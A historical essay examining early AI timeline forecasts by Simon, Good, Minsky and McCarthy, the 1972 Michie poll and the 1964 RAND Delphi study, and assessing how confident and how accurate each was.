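If a unit of output takes half an hour of labor and 0.4 units of capital, and interest is 10 percent, capital costs 0.44. That leaves 0.56 for labor, or an hourly wage of 1.12. If better machines cut the capital requirement to 0.3, capital costs 0.33 and the wage rises to 1.34. Reducing the labor required also raises the wage. As long as the interest rate stays the same, Simon concluded, technical progress can only raise real wages.

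The weak point is the interest rate. If an economy full of capable machines needs much more capital than people are willing to save, interest rates rise and workers can lose the gain. Simon acknowledged this possibility but evidently did not expect it to matter. The economist Ben Moll, commenting on the same blog, mentioned work with two colleagues in which the result does not hold for this reason. The equation also assumes that production will keep needing labor, which is safe enough for most machines but less so for machines that can do any work a person can.

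Simon seems not to have expected an upheaval. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he argued that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment, and noted that American unemployment was below 4 percent after half a century of rapid technical advance. He predicted an average income of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. Doubling in twenty years requires growth of about 3.5 percent a year, which is fast, but much slower than one might expect once machines can do every job. Perhaps he thought people would adopt the machines slowly, or perhaps he had not worked out the consequences of his technical forecast. Either way, his income figures are some evidence for Muehlhauser's milder picture of the life Simon expected, though they don't change what he wrote about capability.

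Langlois finds that the economic predictions of 1960 "hold up remarkably well". Simon expected machines to take over predictable work, and people to move into maintaining the machines, designing products and organizations, managing whatever is not routine, and serving one another. "Perhaps more of us will be salesmen," he wrote. He started from the idea that there are two ways to cope with an unpredictable environment: build something adaptable, or make the environment more predictable. Langlois gives the example of crossing America. The early explorers relied on human legs, which can manage almost any ground, while the railroad companies laid tracks for a fast machine that can run only on them. Machines take over where it is cheap to make the environment predictable enough for them. Cash machines reduced the number of bank tellers, but the automats of the 1950s, restaurants that served food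 from vending machines, did not replace waiters.

This success does not support Simon's forecast about capability. Simon argued that people would handle grievances because computers, though better at it, would have more valuable things to do. In 1985 people handled grievances because no computer could. The service economy grew as he predicted, but someone who thought in 1960 that machines would never manage flexible work would have expected much the same economy. Langlois suggests that asking whether Simon was wrong about duplicating the brain obscures the real issue, because economics governs which machines people build. That may explain why firms prefer specialized machines, but it does not support a claim that general ones would be technically possible by a certain year.

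### Ill-structured problems in 1973 and after

In 1973, six years after the first deadline passed, Simon returned to the problems of the sick-leave policy and the school system in his paper *The Structure of Ill-Structured Problems*. He argued, in a passage quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, that there is "no real boundary" between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason to think that AI would need "new and hitherto unknown types of problem solving processes" to handle ill-structured ones. His main example was an architect designing a house. The job as a whole is vague, but the architect breaks it into smaller problems, each definite enough to solve, and recalls new requirements along the way.

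If Simon was right, the founders of AI already had the essential methods and needed only more knowledge and labor, which would help explain why the missed deadlines didn't trouble him much. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think he overlooked a fundamental difference between well-defined problems, such as chess, and the problems executives face. Simon even argued that chess is not well-structured, because no computer can search it to the end. They reply that a game can be proved intractable only if its rules are well defined. Nothing can happen in chess that the rules don't allow, whereas executives deal with people who break rules, renegotiate them and change their minds about what they want.

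The architect shows that people can break a vague problem into definite ones, but a programmer still had to give the General Problem Solver a definite problem. Simon seems to have partly changed his view by 1997, when he and Munakata wrote that computers would have to learn patterns for themselves from the task at hand, because "human programming cannot do the job". Machines that learned from enormous amounts of text can now draft a sick-leave policy on request. Samuel's program had already learned in the 1950s, but Simon did not have learning on this scale in mind in 1973.

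Simon never gave up his claim about machine capability. Three years after the 1980 deadline, he told Staples (1983), in *Computer intelligence*, that he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do, but this time he gave no date. When Stewart asked in 1994 whether a program could have devised Simon's own theory of decision making, he answered, "In principle, yes," but admitted he did not know how to write it that month.

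## What Minsky, McCarthy and Good expected, and how sure they were

Simon gave dates, but he never said how far off he thought they might be. Two people asked in 1960 when a machine would match the human mind could both have answered "1980" with very different degrees of confidence. One might have been astonished to be still waiting in 1985, while the other would not have been surprised to wait until 2030.

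Minsky, McCarthy and Good all gave some indication of how sure they were. Good's forecasts are the easiest to examine because he expressed his uncertainty in numbers.

### Good's estimates

Good had broken codes at Bletchley Park with Michie, and much of his later work as a statistician was on measuring degrees of belief. In a 1959 report that Muehlhauser quotes, he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop, if people managed it at all within the next hundred years. He thought it more likely than not that they would.

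Dividing 20 years by 1.5 gives a little over 13, and multiplying gives 30, so Good's range ran from 1972 to 1989, with a central date of 1979. Because he multiplied instead of adding, the range extends ten years after the central date but less than seven years before it. That seems right for a research project, which can easily overrun by its full planned length but can't finish early by that much.

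The condition makes the forecast less bold than it looks. Good didn't say how likely the true date was to fall within his range. Suppose, with invented figures, that he saw a 60 percent chance of success within the century and, given that success, a two-in-three chance that it would come between 1972 and 1989. The overall chance of success in those years would be 0.6 × 2/3, or 40 percent. He could then give 1979 as his best guess and still think that the machine would probably not arrive between 1972 and 1989.

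In 1962 Good offered a date and an argument. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had a human form for only about a million of those years. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could then probably build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected "explosive" progress in science to follow.

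The argument assumes that the time evolution took to produce something is a good guide to how hard it is to engineer. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how many years of engineering separated the programs of 1962 from a lizard. Good called his date, 1978, a guess "for what it is worth". He estimated the cost as 10 to the power of 8.7, plus or minus 1, which is about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. He gave no range for the date, which is odd, because a $5 billion project would surely take longer to pay for than a $50 million one.

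In his best-known paper on the subject, from 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 he put the date at 1994, plus or minus ten years.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | Date | Lead time | Stated uncertainty |
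|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 | 20 years | 1972 to 1989, if within a century |
| 1962 | An explosion in science led by machines | 1978 | 16 years | None for the date |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | Up to about 35 years | More probable than not |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 24 years | 1984 to 2004 |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his estimate from 1978 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24.

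A forecaster can keep moving a date back without making a mistake. If a discovery has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, regardless of how long people have been looking for it, the average wait is 20 years in 1959 and still 20 years in 1970. An ideal forecaster would therefore move the expected date back by one year every year. Good moved his date twice as fast as that. He may have been aiming at a harder target by 1970, since an ultraintelligent machine is more than a useful brain. But his 1962 scenario already included a machine of Newton's ability designing its own successor, so the change of target probably explains only part of the delay. It is more likely that he had come to think the problem was harder. To his credit, he changed his mind eight years before the old date arrived.

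In 1970 Good moved his best guess from 1978 to 1994, but in proportion to the wait he was almost as confident as before. His new range, which excluded 1978, began 14 years ahead and ended 34 years ahead, so the longest wait was about 2.4 times the shortest. In 1959 the ratio was 2.25.

### What would have proved Good wrong

These forecasts differ in what it takes to refute them. By January 1979, anyone could see that Good's forecast for 1978 had failed. But because Good had not said how sure he was, nobody could tell whether he had made a serious error or a casual guess that turned out wrong.

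The range from 1984 to 2004 gave him 21 years in which to be right, so critics had to wait longer to judge it. But they learned more from its failure, because a missed range is evidence that the forecaster misjudged his own accuracy as well as the date. That evidence isn't conclusive, since few people who give a range mean that nothing outside it can happen.

A probability is harder still to refute. Someone who says that a machine is "more probable than not" by the end of 2000 allows for a substantial chance that it won't arrive. If one forecaster had put the chance at 55 percent and another at 95 percent, they would have left a 45 percent and a 5 percent chance of no machine, so its absence at the end of 2000 would count nine times as heavily against the second forecaster. Good's wording implies a probability above 50 percent, but he didn't give a figure, so we can't say exactly how badly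 his 1965 forecast did.

Good's 1959 estimate of 20 years applied only if someone built the artificial brain by 2059. He also said that success within the century was more likely than not, so once 1989 had passed without such a brain, one of his two expectations had to be wrong. His range was wrong if the brain came between 1990 and 2059, and his expectation of success within the century was wrong if it came later or never. For anyone who counts the AI systems of the 2020s as really useful artificial brains, the range was wrong by more than thirty years.

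### What Minsky published

In 1961 Minsky said he was "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" and wrote, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He believed Simon and his colleagues agreed.

This claim is weaker than it first appears. Minsky was 33 and lived until 2016, so "our lifetime" turned out to be another 55 years for him. The word "may" also makes the sentence compatible with almost any outcome. Someone could have written it honestly whether they thought the chance was 10 percent or 70 percent. Minsky's other remarks that year suggest he was closer to the optimistic end of that range. He even thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas.

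In September 1966 Minsky wrote that machines could, in principle, improve themselves. He said existing programs were "not quite smart enough" and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. But once people had devised programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin, and it was not clear that anyone could control the result. The passage, which Scientific American reprinted in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, gives no date for this.

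Minsky made his clearest forecast in a 1967 textbook. He wrote that within a generation machines would master all but a "few compartments of intellect", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This is close to a forecast of human-level machine intelligence. In 1961 he had written "may", but now he wrote "I am convinced", so he was asking readers to rely on the forecast.

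Minsky's forecast was confident but gave no exact date. If a generation is 20 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1987 and 1997. The forecast had failed even by the later date, unless "few" and "substantially" are read very loosely. In 1997 a computer could beat the world chess champion, but no program could follow an ordinary conversation or learn an office job. Minsky seems to have changed his mind by 1982, when, according to American Heritage (2001), he admitted that the AI problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

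Minsky had hinted at caution much earlier. In the spring of 1968 his group at MIT demonstrated a computer that used a television camera and a mechanical arm to find blocks on a table and stack them in a tower. Technology Review's *Real-World Machines* (1968) quotes Minsky as saying "We do not like to predict how far artificial intelligence can be carried" using only the current ideas and programming techniques. He added that a problem could look completely insurmountable until a simple new idea removed it.

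This is consistent with the textbook, because people could be expected to have new ideas over a generation. Minsky's conviction depended on those ideas arriving in time, though nobody had measured how quickly they came. He was not claiming that more work on the programs of 1967 would be enough.

Much later, Minsky recalled that Stanley Kubrick, while preparing the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had asked him whether computers would speak coherently by 2001, and that he had answered that they would have very good voices but probably wouldn't understand very well what they were saying. That answer is hard to reconcile with the conviction in his textbook, from about the same time, that machines would master nearly every part of the intellect within a generation. The textbook is better evidence of what he expected, because he wrote it before anyone knew the outcome, whereas he told the Kubrick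 story afterwards and pointed out that he had been right.

### The *Life* magazine quotation

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* on November 20, 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky had recently told him there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later.

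On this account, Minsky expected human-level machine intelligence between 1973 and 1978. Darrach described his manner as one of "quiet certitude". Even if Minsky did give the numbers, that reporter's impression is the only evidence of how confident he was.

Minsky denied having said it. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, writes that he did so vehemently as soon as he saw the article, and Pamela McCorduck, another historian, mentions a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up". The early denial is stronger evidence than the later one, because by 1997 he had good reason to disown a failed forecast, but when the article came out, even the earliest date was still more than two years away. He might still have denied it then because he was embarrassed in front of his colleagues. Nobody seems to have the text of the rebuttal, and in 2016 Muehlhauser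 was still asking whether a copy survived, so it's hard to know which statements Minsky disputed.

Readers have good reason to distrust Darrach. His article was about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute controlled by a computer in a nearby room. Darrach described watching it roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, look into one room after another, find a block on a platform, push a ramp into place, drive up it and knock the block off. Bertram Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told McCorduck that Darrach saw none of this. The laboratory was changing computer systems during his visits and never gave him a demonstration. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

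Other errors can be checked without relying on anyone's memory. Darrach spelled the robot's name "Shaky" throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that, with the right equipment and some basic instructions, the robot could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth, bridging crevices with planks. According to Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach's moon claim may have exaggerated a real ambition, since the institute's proposal for the project included a long-range goal of automatic reconnaissance in hostile places during the 1970s.

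Raphael worked in California, however, and could not say what Minsky told Darrach at MIT. Some of what Darrach reported from there was accurate. He wrote that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert were trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and quoted Papert as saying it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Minsky and Papert's funding proposal from the following month describes much the same project, with children's stories in place of rhymes. The runaway self-improvement in the disputed quotation also resembles what Minsky had published in 1966. Darrach could have taken that idea from a real conversation and still got the dates wrong.

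The proposal is also the best evidence of what Minsky thought at the time. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) told the Pentagon's research agency that AI did well on puzzles and games, which need little knowledge of the world, but that programs could "hardly approach the competence of a small child" when a task required any understanding of space, time or people's desires. Their example was the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that it drops its meat. A child can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice. To answer the same question, a program would need to know about flattery and that people say things for reasons other than to inform, and nobody had worked out how to give it that knowledge.

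This suggests that Minsky and Papert didn't expect a machine to be able to play office politics by 1978. They were asking for money, so they had good reason to mention the prospect if they believed in it.

But Minsky and Papert were also "convinced", according to the proposal, that less than a million statements could give a powerful intelligence a good grasp of the real world. At 50 statements a day each, 40 people could write a million in about two years. Someone who believed this could imagine very fast progress once the method was right. Minsky and Papert added, though, that no one should start such a project before there were convincing prototypes to choose from, and that they were only exploring the problems of making a prototype.

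Darrach also claimed to have checked the forecast with other AI researchers, many of whom found it somewhat wishful. He wrote that a common remark was "Give us 15 years," which would have meant 1985. Darrach named none of these researchers, so their estimate is only as reliable as his reporting. The estimate isn't absurd, since a minority of the computer scientists in a 1972 poll gave dates almost as early, but it adds little support for the claim that Minsky had said three to eight years.

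The *Life* forecast is best left out of the record of Minsky's views, because Darrach's word is the only evidence for it. Minsky may have said something similar, perhaps as the hopeful end of a much wider range. The 1967 forecast, which was also quite wrong, is safer evidence of his views because he wrote it himself.

Other quotations have also become more extreme with time. In *Life*, Minsky worried about computers getting control and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," but he gave no date. American Heritage quotes him as adding to his 1967 forecast, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." This looks like a garbled version of the same remark that adds a deadline and drops "if we're lucky."

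### McCarthy's five to five hundred years

The evidence for McCarthy's early optimism is second-hand. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started the Stanford AI project in 1963, the aim was to build "a fully intelligent machine" within ten years, which seemed plausible at the time. Moravec only came to Stanford in the 1970s, so he was presumably repeating what people there had told him. Even if he was right, having this goal doesn't prove that McCarthy expected to meet it, though few people set themselves a ten-year goal they consider hopeless. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's expectations in this period were close to Simon's and Minsky's.

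By 1972 McCarthy had a different view. In a letter to Michie on April 21, he outlined what he would say at Michie's small conference on the social implications of machine intelligence, held that June at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. He thought that programs could probably be made more intelligent than humans in every way, but that nobody knew how long this would take. It could be five years or five hundred. Some fundamental discoveries were missing, and most likely people had not yet identified the fundamental problems. The work might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's.

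Muehlhauser could trace this estimate only to 1977, when a reporter quoted McCarthy as saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. The letter shows that McCarthy held this view at least five years earlier, before the British government cut its funding for AI research in response to the Lighthill report. So he didn't adopt it as an excuse after the field ran into trouble with its sponsors.

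Minsky defended himself in the 1997 interview by saying that around 1970 he had shared McCarthy's "realism", which he remembered as an estimate of four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. However, McCarthy was making the same point in private only 17 months after the *Life* article, so Minsky could well have heard it from him by then. That makes Minsky's recollection more believable, though it does not show that he agreed at the time.

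The range from 1977 to 2472 is too wide to be very informative without some idea of which parts McCarthy thought most likely. If he considered every year in it equally likely, there was only a 3 percent chance of success within 20 years and an even chance by about 2224. If he instead thought the wait was as likely to fall between 5 and 10 years as between 10 and 20, or between 20 and 40, and so on for each doubling, there was a 30 percent chance within 20 years and an even chance by 2022. Both opinions fit his words, but only the second would have given a government a fairly strong reason to prepare for intelligent machines in the 1970s.

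The estimate was also almost impossible to refute, since only a human-level machine before 1977, or none by 2472, would fall outside it. Unlike Good's ranges, it was useful mainly because of the reason McCarthy gave. If AI still needs a new idea, there is no point in counting the remaining years of work until someone has had it. The following year, Simon took nearly the opposite position, denying that AI needed any new kind of problem-solving process.

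McCarthy went further in a May 1974 draft essay for general readers, writing that nobody could estimate how far off human-level programs were. He thought conceptual breakthroughs would almost certainly have to come first, because until then nobody could say what programs to write. He listed some things a general intelligence would have to know, such as how its own actions affect events, and admitted that nobody could complete the list, "more from confusion than from lack of diligence".

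He had evidence for this from games. The best chess programs had a tournament rating of about 1750, well below the 2200 needed for master level, and had hardly improved in several years. In Go, the best program could not beat "the rankest beginner". McCarthy blamed the weak play on missing mechanisms, such as a way to recognize and evaluate separate parts of a position, and thought that faster computers alone would not yet bring large advances.

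McCarthy still made vaguer predictions about narrower tasks. He expected applications in automatic driving and automatic assembly in the fairly near future. He was more confident about tasks he could at least describe than about general intelligence, which he could not.

McCarthy's practical conclusion, that it was "too early to speculate" about the social consequences, is harder to defend. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the Serbelloni conference from archives. Michie gave the participants a survey that asked when machines would approach adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years. McCarthy's upper limit was 500 years, ten times the longest time on the scale. He had warned Michie in the letter that they might waste each other's time, though he did attend.

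Powell considers the participants' claims that it was too early disingenuous, because they were speculating freely about what AI would do. McCarthy's planned talk, for example, included a confident prediction that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better. The charge seems a little harsh, since a person can be sure what a machine would be good for without knowing when it will exist. McCarthy also argued that decisions about human-level AI could wait until people understood it well enough to build it, and that they could then ask the machine for advice. But if it might take only five years, the lower end of his range, and if such a machine would become far more intelligent than people with the next generation of computers, as he also believed, there might be very little time left to ask.

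## Whether the famous forecasts were typical of the field

Simon, Minsky and Good put dates on their forecasts, and writers have quoted them ever since. Most of their colleagues gave no dates, so these few famous forecasts don't show what the rest of the field expected.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the cases we see are not a fair sample of all cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 100 researchers, of whom 20 expect human-level machine intelligence within twenty years and 80 expect it to take longer. Half of the optimists publish a date, because it makes an exciting end to a lecture. Only one doubter in twenty publishes a forecast, because editors have little interest in "not for a long time". A historian who collects every published forecast will find ten from optimists and four from doubters, and may conclude that 71 percent of the field was optimistic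 when the true figure was 20 percent. The distortion grows if a journalist then quotes only the boldest of the fourteen.

Optimists in AI were probably more likely than doubters to publish forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of the field's early publications contain nothing about how soon to expect human-level machines, and he suggests that doubters may have had less motive than optimists to write about it. Michie was one leader who held back. In 1973 he wrote that primitive working models of a general thinking system "now seem not very far off", but he gave no date of his own for near-human performance. He printed other people's estimates instead, because he thought forecasting had no objective basis.

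The most striking prediction attributed to a person can also overshadow the others. In 1964 Burck reported Minsky's prediction that in thirty years, or by 1994, computers would be smarter than people in many ways. Minsky also thought that a computer might manage a reasonable conversation in ten years, or in five if researchers worked hard, but "if we loaf, we may never have it." The thirty-year prediction agrees well with the "generation" in his 1967 textbook, but it is less striking than the three to eight years attributed to him in *Life*, which he denied having said.

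Selection also affects who enters the field, because people who think a goal is hopeless rarely devote their careers to it. Even a complete poll of AI researchers would probably find more optimism than a poll of scientists in general.

### The 1972 poll

The best evidence about ordinary researchers is an opinion poll from 1972, which Michie published in Nature the following February. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at adult human level. They also gave estimates for significant industrial spin-off, for contributions from AI to the study of the brain, and for contributions from the study of the brain to AI.

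When asked about the consequences, most participants thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. About half of those who answered a question about intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". As a group, they seem to have taken the prospect of such machines seriously.

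Most of them also expected a long wait. The results Muehlhauser reports for adult human-level intelligence add up to 101 percent because of rounding.

| Expected wait | Share of answers | Latest date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 | Wrong |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None | Not refuted |

Simon's deadline of 1980 was only eight years away at the time of the poll. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, describes the participants as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. That leaves room for very few shorter answers, so hardly anyone in the poll still expected Simon's machine by 1980. About a quarter of the participants gave answers near Good's date of 1994 or near 1987, the earliest date that fits Minsky's forecast of a generation, so those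 dates were less unusual.

The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, but that figure is imprecise. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that there seem to have been only five possible answers, so people who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If the middle group's expectations were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the true median was about 42 years, or 2014. The top category is even less precise, because it groups someone who expected the machine in 2030 with someone who expected it in 2500.

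Nobody seems to know how the organizers chose the 67 participants, or how many people declined to take part. AI Impacts adds that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll. Grace counts only 63 respondents, presumably because four people skipped this question. Even if the 63 had been a random sample, the 27 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The participants don't seem to have indicated how confident they were, so "50 years" could mean an even chance by 2022 or near certainty.

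When Grace wrote in 2015, only the answers of 20 years or less had failed, and almost three-quarters of the participants could still be right. The 50-year answers failed too in 2022, when there was still no human-level machine. There is none in late 2026 either, although machines have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

The median is therefore at least four years too early. If human-level machine intelligence arrives in 2030, to take an arbitrary date, the median fifty-year forecast will have been eight years too early, an error of 16 percent, while Simon's twenty-year forecast will have been fifty years too early, an error of 250 percent. The poll's accuracy may have been partly luck, given how rough the answers were, but anyone who relied on it in 1972 would have planned much better than someone who relied on Simon.

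### Comparison with later surveys

Grace compared the 1972 poll with the surveys of the following four decades because early AI forecasts have a reputation for absurd optimism. The computer scientists polled in 1972 expected a longer wait for human-level machines than the respondents in almost all the later surveys, which had medians of thirty to forty years. The later respondents gave shorter forecasts even though they had seen many more years of research fail to produce such a machine.

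Whether this makes the 1972 group less optimistic depends on the measure. A 2012 survey with a median of 35 years would point to 2047, 25 years later than the 1972 group's date of 2022. The earlier group expected the whole job to take 66 years from the Dartmouth workshop, and the later group expected it to take 91. By that measure, the earlier group was more optimistic about how hard the problem was. Grace acknowledges the difference in dates but notes that participants in recent surveys still gave human-level AI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2022, so the old median did not seem ridiculous.

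Lead time, the number of years between a forecast and the date it predicts, is the right measure for testing the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Grace's argument succeeds on that measure, because most of the computer scientists polled in 1972 did not think AI was twenty years away.

Grace also argues that the 63 participants can hardly have been the outliers. A database of published forecasts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned holds only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so if those disagree with the poll, the eleven are the unusual ones. This argument is convincing for the early 1970s but weaker for earlier years, because people may have changed their minds between a 1960 forecast and a 1972 poll. Good, for example, pushed his own date back by 16 years between 1962 and 1970.

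The database apparently counts this poll twice. Its second survey from the period, which has much the same result, comes from a 1973 conference paper in which researchers at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute reprinted the poll's results. Anyone who averages the early forecasts without removing the duplicate will give the poll double weight.

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) also reports a new study. The researchers described products that might result from progress in AI and asked experts in the field to estimate when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. Asking for both dates is better than asking for one, because a machine can work in a laboratory long before anyone can sell it. The experts also judged whether possible uses of the products were likely and desirable.

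A company could sell a very useful reading machine that did nothing else, so predicted dates for products are not predicted dates for human-level machine intelligence. Firschein and colleagues were cautious about the larger goal, writing that machines were "still remote" from intelligence as complex as human thought. Two of the four worked at the Stanford Research Institute, the home of the robot Shakey. Three years earlier, *Life* had reported that researchers thought fifteen years might be enough to reach human-level intelligence.

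### The 1964 RAND study

There is much less evidence from before 1972. The most elaborate early exercise, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), covered the next fifty years and used the Delphi method, which Helmer had helped develop at RAND.

Committees are often poor at forecasting, because members defer to the most eminent or persuasive person in the room and dislike retreating from opinions they have stated in public. To avoid these problems, the Delphi method has each expert answer a questionnaire alone. The organizers then tell everyone the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. Experts whose answers lie far from the majority explain why, and the others read their reasons. Everyone can then revise their answers, and the process is repeated for several rounds.

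Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The six panels covered subjects ranging from space travel to the prevention of war, and each went through four rounds about two months apart. For many items, the experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among a series of periods, and the organizers calculated the year by which each expert gave the event an even chance.

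The panel on automation considered the prospect of computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, which goes beyond human-level machine intelligence. At least a quarter of the panel effectively answered "never". The panel on scientific breakthroughs considered the same prospect and agreed that it was decades away, if it ever happened.

Gordon and Helmer thought ambiguity caused some of the disagreement, so they changed the item for the automation panel. In the third round, they asked about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests" and scores above 150. The median was now 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to between 1984 and 2000.

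They presented this as an example of how better wording can produce agreement, but the agreement came partly from replacing a hard question with an easier one. A program that could pass an IQ test and do nothing else would satisfy the final version, even though it couldn't do office work. The panel's forecast of 1990 was therefore for something much narrower than Simon had in mind, and it was ten years later than his deadline.

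The method also produced some of the narrowing. Across all the items that the panels considered more than once, the typical spread of answers fell to about five-eighths of its original size. Panelists may have been persuaded by their colleagues' reasons or may have wanted not to stand out. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that reporting the majority's opinion puts some anonymous pressure on the rest, so this agreement is weak evidence that a date is right.

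In their picture of the year 2000, Gordon and Helmer summarized the result as "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* uses this phrase as an example of a forecast too vague to score, since it is unclear whether a machine that only does well on IQ tests would count. The phrase is too vague, but the item it summarizes specified a test, a score and a date, which Gordon and Helmer left out when they rewrote their results as a story about the future.

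The RAND study is more useful on confidence, which the 1972 poll did not measure. Several panels gave both the year by which they thought an event had an even chance of happening and the year by which they were 90 percent sure it would happen. The second date was typically 1.8 times as far away. If the same ratio held for the IQ machine, the panel's 90 percent date would have been about 2011.

If someone who answered "50 years" in the 1972 poll meant to be 90 percent sure, the same ratio would put an even chance at about 28 years, in 2000. The participants might then have been considerably more optimistic than their median suggests, though still less optimistic than Simon.

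The automation panel was a poor sample of AI researchers. Panels returned about 14 or 15 questionnaires a round on average, and the membership kept changing. Gordon and Helmer conceded that less informed participants, including volunteers from other panels, had diluted the answers of the real experts. The study's later record does not settle how good the experts were, either. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective from RAND itself, counts automated translation among the successes. But Gordon and Helmer had expected translating machines to be improving worldwide communication by 1984. Bauman does not check whether the successes came on time, and Simon's record would also look good if dates were ignored.

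### What researchers believed around 1960

In 1960, the year of Simon's twenty-year forecast, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group in his paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. The group estimated that machines alone would not be able to do much thinking or problem solving "of military significance" until 1980. Muehlhauser quotes the passage as an example of a more conservative view.

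The study group's forecast has the same date as Simon's but describes a much smaller capability. A machine that planned supply routes without help might satisfy the group, whereas Simon's would have to do any work a person can do. If the members had thought Simon was right, they would presumably have expected machines to solve significant military problems well before 1980.

Licklider was less sure than the study group. He wanted people and computers to work as partners, with people setting the goals and computers doing the routine work. He reckoned that the group's estimate left about five years to develop this partnership and fifteen to use it before machines could manage alone. But he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", a range almost as wide as McCarthy's five to five hundred years.

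Burck's article in Fortune gives a broader picture of opinion in 1964. He wrote that researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" about what they expected to achieve and even about what they had achieved. Some thought no machine would ever form concepts and generalize as people do, while others believed that the problem was nearly solved. Burck discussed Simon, Newell and Minsky under the heading "The optimistic extremists", so at least one well-informed reporter did not consider them typical.

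He also quoted John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who disagreed about almost everything else. They compared researchers in the field to pioneers at the edge of a new continent who had tested their axes on twigs and made boats of paper, and said the continent might turn out to be "two light-years across".

Even moderates could be too optimistic. Samuel, whom Burck placed close to the center of the field, rejected the idea that computers would develop wills of their own and insisted that they could do only what people understood well enough to teach them. But he also thought that in twenty years or so, businessmen might be able to discuss tasks and problems with a computer almost as they did with other employees. That would have been about 1984, but computers could not do this until the 2020s, some forty years later.

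By 1972, Simon's date was far more optimistic than the opinion of the field, and Minsky's was more optimistic than most. It is harder to say how unusual the two men were when they made their forecasts. The doubts that Shannon and the engineer John Pierce expressed in 1961 show that the field was not unanimous, but two doubters and two optimists are too few to show what most researchers believed. Many researchers may also have been more hopeful in 1960 than they were after machine translation failed and Simon's chess deadline passed unmet.

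The closest thing to a poll from those years was a chart by the mathematician Edward Moore. It arranged many of the scientists who worked with computers by how far they thought the machines resembled the brain or could think, from those who regarded computers as glorified slide rules to those who believed computers were already doing something close to thinking. Shannon, who described the chart in 1961, said that Moore had put him "a little left of center", slightly toward the believers. Because the chart recorded views on what computers were like rather than when they would match people, it could not have supplied a median date, but it would have shown how many scientists in the field held views close to Simon's and Minsky's. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy.

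## Why early programs did not grow into general intelligence

The early programs did what their makers reported. The Logic Theorist proved theorems, and Samuel's program outplayed him at checkers. The forecasts failed because later programs did not advance to the ordinary conversation, common sense and practical work that the most optimistic researchers had expected.

### The first-step fallacy

The first-step fallacy is the assumption that success on a simple case is the first part of a continuous path to the general case. Someone who has learned to say "good morning" in Japanese has made a start, but can't tell from that how long it will take to become fluent.

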